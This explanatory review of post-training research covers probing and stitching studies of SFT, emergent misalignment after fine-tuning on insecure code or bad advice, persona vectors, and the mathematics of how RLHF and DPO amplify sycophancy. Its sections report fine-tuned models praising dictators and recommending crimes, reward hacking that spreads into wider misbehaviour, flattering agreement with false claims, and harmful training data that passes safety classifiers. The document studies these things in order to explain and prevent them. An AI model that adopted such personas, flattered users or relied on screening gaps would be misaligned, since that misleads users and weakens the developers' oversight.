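| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 | 0.39 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

OLMo 3's score of 0.39 and the Gemma base models' scores on negated statements are less reliable because those models assigned most of their probability to words other than the two permitted answers.

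Probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, including the base models that answered badly. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models called nearly every statement false. Laubrock found a likely reason by training a probe on simple statements without "not" and applying it to the negated ones. In these two base models, the probe labelled true negated statements false and false ones true, as if it tracked whether the city was in the country and ignored the negation. After SFT, the same probe labelled them correctly.

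OLMo 2 and Apertus have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In both models, the fall on the summaries and the improvement on negated statements happened mainly during SFT. The SFT data may explain why one fell and the other improved. OLMo 2's SFT data contains 2,685 requests to judge whether statements are true, but a search found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text.

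To test the role of the data, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. The added judgments raised d′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper texts and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chat messages. Some cues that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in the chats, and the fine-tuned model evidently judged the chats by the news cues. Its answers on individual chats correlated at 0.68 with those of a probe trained to recognise AI-written news from the base model's activations.

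The probes for the texts themselves hardly changed. A small amount of SFT data can therefore determine which of its existing information a model uses in its answers, and in which direction. The official SFT made OLMo 2 worse at judging authorship, but training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations did not reproduce that decline, so its cause is still unexplained.

### Where the change sits

SFT doesn't change a model's architecture, so researchers can join the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, a method called model stitching. When Laubrock replaced the first 8 of the 32 layers in the SFT version of Apertus with the base model's, d′ on the summaries rose to 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. The reverse hybrid, with only its first 8 layers from the SFT version, scored −0.50. The lower layers therefore mattered most for the summaries, which suggests that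 SFT changed more than how the model words its answer. For negated statements, the middle layers mattered most.

Some hybrids scored higher or lower than both source models. Stitching therefore identifies weights that can transfer the difference between the two models, but it does not show where the network computes that difference.

Activation patching can show where in the prompt the change occurs. At layer 16 of OLMo 2 and Apertus, swapping activations at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the whole difference in authorship judgments between the base and SFT versions, while swapping them at the text itself had no effect. In lower layers of Apertus, the text's activations carried part of the difference. The statement's activations carried even more of it for negated statements in OLMo 2. Patching them into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement,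 which shows that SFT had changed how the model represents those statements.

Research on chat models also suggests that some of the changes are concentrated at the chat template, the marker tokens that show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for both models. Some features appeared only in the chat model, such as one for false claims by the user and another for questions about the model's feelings. About 40% of these chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens.

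Minder and colleagues then ran the chat model's upper layers on the base model's activations, except at the template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did. The method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs.

A language model stores a summary of each token position in its key-value cache, which attention reads when the model processes later tokens. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned models on 12 narrow tasks and swapped these caches between the fine-tuned and original versions. One task taught a model to answer in German whatever the language of the question. The original model also answered mostly in German when it received the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt, and the fine-tuned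 model stopped doing so when it received the original's.

Refusing harmless requests also generally transferred in this way, and agreeing with false claims did to a lesser extent. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly did not transfer, and needed the fine-tuned weights while the model was writing. The transferable behaviour depended mainly on the system prompt and template positions, whose tokens are the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning acts at these positions like learned steering, switching on behaviour that the original model could already produce.

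These results may not describe a full post-training run, since the original models had already been through instruction tuning and the main experiments used a gentle form of fine-tuning. With a tenfold higher learning rate, the model taught to answer in German still did so in 64% of responses when it was given the original model's cache. Template tokens may not be special in themselves, since Laubrock's plain prompts had no template and the change still appeared at the positions after the text. The change may occur wherever the task is posed.

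Even when a behaviour appears to come from the late layers, it may depend on changes further down. Yifan Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured this dependence by combining the early layers U and late layers L of a base model B and its descendant D in all four ways:

$$C = [Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)] - [Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)]$$

Y is how much higher, in logits, a combination scores the descendant's next token than the base model's. C is near zero if the new late layers add the same amount to Y with either model's early layers, and positive if they add more with the early layers trained alongside them. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the new late layers added 2.44 logits with their own early layers and 0.76 with the base model's, so C was 1.68. In a model fine-tuned for mathematics, however, the late layers added about as much with either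 model's early layers.

A controlled experiment shows that two fine-tuned models can give the same answers while dividing the work between their layers quite differently. Yifan Zhou trained pairs of models on identical responses in formats such as JSON and XML. One model in each pair received the format request in ordinary words, and the other received a meaningless code that it had to learn. Learning the code increased C in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits in one base model and 4.18 in the other.

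### Learning when to use an ability

Reasoning is a harder test for the hypothesis, because models that write out long reasoning before they answer do far better at mathematics than their base models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, examined whether base models already have the necessary skills. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort reasoning sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards taking that step.

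The base model then wrote the solutions with occasional help. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the software used the reasoning model's activations to identify the category of step and added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. The largest base model, with 32 billion weights, went from 69.5% to 95.5% on school mathematics, even though only about 12% of tokens were steered. The reasoning model scored 97.2%. Steering with random vectors of the same size gave worse results than no steering. Those base models could evidently carry out the steps but mainly lacked the timing, which the reasoning model still supplied.

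The method closed only about a tenth of the gap for four other models, which had learned to reason through SFT on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while this kind of SFT adds new steps or substantially changes old ones. They acknowledge that the figure could also be low because they failed to find good steering vectors. If their reading is right, SFT on a stronger model's reasoning is a clear exception to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

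### What is left of the hypothesis

Post-training mostly preserves the information about the input in a base model's representations. Exceptions include negation in OLMo 2 and perhaps reasoning learned from a stronger model. The direction associated with refusal seems to change more than the one associated with truthfulness.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes more than format and style. By adjusting weights in the early and middle layers, it can change which information an answer depends on, and this can make a judgment much better or worse. When an assistant gets something wrong, the information it needed may therefore still be in its activations. Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 12 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

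## Why can fine-tuning on a narrow task change behaviour in unrelated areas?

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts weights that a model uses for every prompt, so training on one subject can change its answers about others. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues described an extreme case in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. After they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The term "emergent misalignment" now means any broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples.

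The best-supported explanation is that the fine-tuning examples strengthen a persona, a consistent character that the model can already simulate. There is good causal evidence that representations of character are involved, but it is less clear that they are the reason the behaviour spreads to unrelated areas.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary requests for Python code paired with responses that contained security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, to exclude garbled text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, by this measure, 20% of the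 answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

In the most informative control, the responses contained the same insecure code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so neither learning to write insecure code nor fine-tuning for that long is enough to cause it. (Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but that is a different effect.) The difference had to come from the requests, which gave the assistant an innocent reason to write the code only in the control. The control does not show how the network represents that difference.

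The control has not always worked. When Nadaf repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Ordinary secure code gives a clearer contrast. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, separately on secure and insecure code. Mean alignment scores were 82 to 96 after secure code and 42 to 68 after insecure code.

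Percentages from different studies are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can change the percentage substantially.

### Persona features and persona vectors

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect does not depend on code. They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct sets did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the loss of safety training is unlikely to be the main cause.

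Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour too. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training draws on something the model already represents.

They looked for it by model diffing, or comparing two versions of a model to find what a training step changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. After steering the original model with each of the top 1,000, they kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while the text stayed coherent.

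Wang and colleagues named the strongest of these features "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire. Reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

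Different features can affect different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas a satire feature did cause errors. The toxic persona feature's activation still separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the test questions revealed no misalignment until the share reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

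Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, reach similar representations from the other end, starting with a description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the vector as a difference between two averages:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

Researchers can find a vector for a trait such as evil by comparing a model's activations under an "evil" system prompt with its activations under a kind one. When Chen and colleagues added vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination to a model's activations, each produced the matching behaviour. Fine-tuning data and system prompts both moved activations along these vectors, so trained and prompted changes of character appear to share some internal mechanisms.

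These findings suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, including some that give bad advice. Fine-tuning on bad advice can reduce the loss by strengthening such a character, including its other habits. Strengthening the same persona direction would make both insecure code and advice to rob a bank more probable, so under the gradient rule for supervised fine-tuning, training on one would raise the probability of the other.

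### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns this into a general account of AI assistants. A language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, a developer should ask what sort of character would respond to its prompt that way. Training on the example should then make the Assistant more like that character.

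Marks and colleagues put this in words, but Bayes' rule is a natural way to write it. For a character c and training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ),

$$p(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 98% for an honest assistant and 2% for a malicious one (the figures are invented). The honest character answers an ordinary coding request with insecure code 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one insecure example, the two characters have weights of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 and 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0100, so the probability of the malicious one rises to about 50%. A second example raises it to 98%. If the request asks for insecure code as teaching material, both characters supply it equally often, so the probabilities stay at 98% and 2%.

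The account also covers cases unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then wrote that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

However, gradient descent does not literally apply Bayes' rule, and the account is hard to refute because almost any behaviour would fit some character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour is evidence for their model, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. They also warn that existing tools may detect features reused from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

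### Blocking a persona during training

Wang and colleagues found their features by examining models that were already misaligned, so those features might reflect the misalignment without having caused it. In an experiment published in July 2026, Nadaf avoided this problem by extracting the persona representation before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write neutral responses in four subject areas, then process each response under two system prompts. One described the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the wording of the response was identical, any difference in the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. In each subject area, the main directions of difference formed a subspace of four dimensions out of 5,120. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and their shared core lay mostly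 outside a similar subspace for writing style.

If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace, subtracting PPᵀh from the activations h removes the persona component. Nadaf did this at several layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, and tried three related interventions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
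| Add it to the original model at increasing strength | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment from a random vector of the same size |
| Remove it from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | About a third fewer | No reduction from a random subspace |

The first two results are strong evidence that this subspace can control broad misalignment. The third suggests that fine-tuning does not encode the persona in the weights along the same directions in which it appears in the activations, and that changes elsewhere in the weights can still produce it. The comparison is not exact, because the gradient experiments trained fewer of the model's weight matrices. The last result shows that once the behaviour has formed, much of it can persist without the subspace.

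The main problem with the 0% figure is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, as its rate of bad advice in the training subject fell from 90% to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from playing any bad character, leaving no narrow behaviour to generalise. Nadaf also tested only one model and extracted the subspace after that model had been instruction-tuned, so the experiment does not show that pretraining created the subspace.

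Other ways of suppressing a persona can make misalignment worse. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) on a model with 7 billion weights, in which steering away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering.

### Where persona features come from

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for the kind of text behind such features. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. As in GPT-4o, the harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreak characters, and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity. Steering with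 a single feature raised misalignment in Gemma 3 27B to 62%, well above the level after fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature that could cause misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' developers have not released their pretraining data, so the researchers used this public collection instead. The ranking shows what each feature responds to, but not which documents created it.

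Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably bring out the misaligned persona they may carry. Vetter and colleagues gave each document a matching user prompt and removed web clutter while keeping the human author's content and tone. After this training, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs, which GPT-4o-mini wrote using the same documents as inspiration, produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with under 10% incoherent. Fine-tuning the same model with the same settings on pairs inspired by random documents produced only 4.0%, so the villainous content did contribute.

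Fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant role. A story about a villain shows the model a villain, but not an assistant that behaves like one. However, the synthetic pairs differed from the web pages in both phrasing and format, and either difference could be responsible.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which human-written fine-tuning data caused emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues had known of no such case. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question on a chemistry forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

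Since forum answers are already in question-and-answer form, format may matter more than machine phrasing. The effect of the upvoted answers is harder to attribute to a bad persona. It may partly reflect general damage to the model, since Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on harmless human-written data led to misaligned answers once the model had become slightly incoherent.

### Rival explanations

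Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from similar data. For each test prompt x, they measured its distance from the training prompts inside the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning:

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x), \mu)$$

Here h(x) is the activation at the end of the prompt, and μ is the average activation for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the farther h(x) was from μ, the less harmful the answers tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 when prompts were grouped into bins of up to 20. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code functions, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

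Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that different harmful datasets lead to one shared misalignment direction. In Olmo 3.1, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Models with similar directions may still rely on different components to produce them (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026).

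Their most direct argument against the evil persona explanation is that models prompted to act evil do not show the distance pattern. Across four models, the average correlation was −0.08 when they were prompted to act evil and −0.75 after they were fine-tuned on insecure code. But the correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and Olmo's was nearly the same whether it was prompted or fine-tuned. Fine-tuning could also teach a model to adopt an evil persona mainly in contexts like those it trained on. Distance helps predict which prompts are most affected, but it does not explain why the answers become malicious instead of merely wrong.

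Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They call this persona-model collapse. They asked each model to play 100 characters and answer 30 moral questions, ten times each. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Each character's answers also became less consistent. Much of both changes came from fine-tuning on code of any kind, and insecure code made them worse. General knowledge scores did not fall detectably.

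They also measured how many directions the activations use to distinguish between characters. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction, the participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio (PR) equals k if k directions carry equal variance and the others carry none. It would not change if every character moved the same distance towards evil. In the last layer of Qwen3-235B, training on insecure code reduced PR by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a point, and each condition was trained only once. These results suggest some collapse, but they don't show that collapse causes the harmful answers.

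Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that a model trained on narrow harmful data becomes broadly misaligned because the broad solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. A dataset of bad medical advice contains no examples of good advice on other subjects, so the loss does not reward a model for limiting the harm to medicine. To limit it, the model would have to learn both the bad behaviour and a condition that restricts it to medicine.

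Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is weak evidence for the argument, because other training methods might find a narrow solution. The argument is also compatible with the persona explanation, because an existing persona direction could make the broad solution easy to learn.

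### Experiments that could separate them

To distinguish the persona explanation from ordinary generalisation, researchers would need a version of Nadaf's experiment in which the model still learns the narrow bad behaviour. If the model still gave bad medical advice after they removed the persona subspace, but behaved well elsewhere, that would show that the bad behaviour spreads through the subspace. If harmful answers still appeared on prompts close to the training data, similarity to that data would be enough to explain at least those answers.

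Costa and Vicente suggest a test for collapse. Developers could fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still became harmful, a change of persona would be enough to cause the harmful behaviour without any collapse.

To test whether the persona subspace makes the broad solution easier to learn than the narrow one, researchers could compare how easily a model learns each solution with and without the subspace. If removing the subspace made the two equally easy to learn, the persona would explain the broad solution's advantage, but if the broad solution were still easier, something else would explain it.

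### Preventing and reversing the spread

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted trait in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to show that trait when it isn't asked to. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. When tested without that prompt, the model very rarely gave misaligned answers. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting rather than bullying.

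A simpler possible explanation is that a prompt that makes bad answers more probable leaves less for training to teach, because examples that a model already assigns high probability to change its weights less. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that the prompts that bring out a trait most strongly also inoculate best, as expected if this explanation is right. But Nadaf found that an inoculation prompt makes the first training step push less towards misaligned answers by changing the step's direction, not by weakening what the model learns. A scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not train these models to the end, so the result covers only the start of learning.

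A model trained with inoculation can still learn the trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the system prompt "You are evil" brought the misaligned behaviour back, and prompts about writing either insecure or secure code did so to some degree. Safety tests that use only the default prompt would miss this behaviour.

Further fine-tuning can reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Training it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on 120 correct health answers instead cut the score to 0.5%. But by the end of the longer training runs, the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore remove most of the broad misbehaviour while leaving some of the tendency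 to write insecure code.

### Harm that screening can miss

Removing visibly harmful examples is not a complete defence. The harmful advice that Vetter and colleagues used had passed safety classifiers, but it still made all four models misaligned. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) also showed, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, that training data can pass safety screening and still cause harm.

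Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that behavioural traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to those traits, which they call subliminal learning. Most emergent misalignment experiments use answers written by other models, so subliminal learning could cause some of their effect. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by including the chemistry forum answers, which people wrote. Those answers still caused broad misalignment, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

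## How does preference training turn ratings into habits?

Supervised fine-tuning requires good example responses, but for many requests, people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Preference training uses these comparisons, usually after supervised fine-tuning. In theory, it multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model, which is a common explanation for sycophancy.

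### From comparisons to rewards

In RLHF, the starting model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers to the raters' choices, they usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

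$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to y₂, r is the reward, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 0.5 gives the response with the higher reward a 62% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

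Suppose a user makes a false claim, and 62% of the time raters prefer a response that agrees with it over one that corrects it. A reward model that fits these choices could give agreement a reward of 1.0 and correction 0.5.

### High reward, with a penalty for change

The next step trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. For each prompt x, the objective is

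$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x, y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and because the model might otherwise settle on a single high-reward answer. The tilt strength β controls how hard training pushes towards high reward. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

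The solution is simple if training can set the probability of every response independently. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged. Adding a little probability to response y changes the objective at a rate of r(x, y) − (1/β) log(π/π₀), minus a constant, so this expression must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

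$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times e^(βr).

Suppose the starting model in the example agrees with the false claim 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%. At β = 2, agreement has a weight of 0.30 × e² = 2.22 and correction has a weight of 0.70 × e¹ = 1.90, so agreement rises to 2.22/4.12, or 54%. The table also shows the results for a model that starts at 1% agreement.

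| Tilt strength β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% |

Raters preferred agreement only 62% of the time, but the first model agrees 76% of the time at β = 4, and a larger β would bring it close to 100%. The objective doesn't make the model's behaviour match the proportions in the ratings. The starting model matters just as much. With the same rewards and β, a model that started out almost always correcting the claim still corrects it 93% of the time.

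### Skipping the reward model

DPO aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of the trained model:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences in reward. This leaves a loss that developers can compute directly from the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l:

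$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

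If raters choose agreement 62% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ is 0.5 for agreement over correction. At β = 2, this again raises the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. In theory, DPO therefore passes on a bias in the ratings just as RLHF does. In practice, the results can differ because DPO normally learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF scores new responses as the model changes.

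### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential solution to work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a user's false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that does this and 0 for one that doesn't. Their main theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

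The left side is the change in the rate of agreement. The covariance on the right is positive if, among the starting model's responses, those that agree tend to have higher values of e^(βr). The same formula holds if A stands for any other behaviour, such as using bullet points.

Because A is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the starting rate of agreement and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting responses. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 at a starting rate of 30% but 0.0099 at 1%, which is why the second model in the example changed so little. A model that gives the correct answer a high probability whatever the user believes is largely protected, even from a biased reward.

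For small β, only average rewards determine whether agreement rises or falls. It rises if agreeing responses receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition. For larger β, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the direction. Suppose every agreeing response receives a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections receive 0 and the other 10% are excellent and receive 5. Corrections then average 0.5, so weak training favours agreement, which rises from 30% to 31% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it falls to 7%, because the excellent corrections now have far more weight. Similarly, a few flattering responses with exceptionally high rewards can make agreement rise even if corrections receive higher rewards on average.

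### From biased raters to a biased reward

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly and there is enough data, the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response, averaged over pairs of the two. In the running example, a 62% preference for the agreeing response has log-odds of 0.5, which matches the gap between rewards of 1.0 and 0.5. If the model fits poorly, a gap is guaranteed only when the raters' bias is large compared with the error in the fit.

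A majority preference for agreement is not enough to create the gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If so, having someone else rate the responses would produce less sycophantic models, but the researchers did not test this.

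The evidence on real preference data is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

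*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested the common explanation more directly, on up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets. It did not find the broad preference for agreement that this explanation predicts. Raters often preferred validating responses when validation was appropriate, for example when the user's claim was true. Any signal in favour of sycophancy appeared only in particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to raters.

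These results undermine the idea that people simply reward flattery, but they are compatible with the theory, which applies to one prompt at a time. A reward gap on some kinds of prompt is enough to increase sycophancy on those prompts. Developers who audit preference data before training would therefore need to examine those kinds of prompt separately. Checking whether raters agree would miss a bias they share, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out.

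### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues compared how three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion weights, score agreement and correction. They took questions with known answers and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any error. The reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for about 30 to 40% of prompts. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, since the two instructions could also have changed how confident or encouraging the responses sounded.

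They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection. A model writes N responses and the software returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. In the running example, the software returns a correction only if all N responses are corrections, so agreement rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% for N = 4. Unlike training, best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so rewards of 0.51 for agreement and 0.50 for correction would have the same effect as 1.0 and 0.5.

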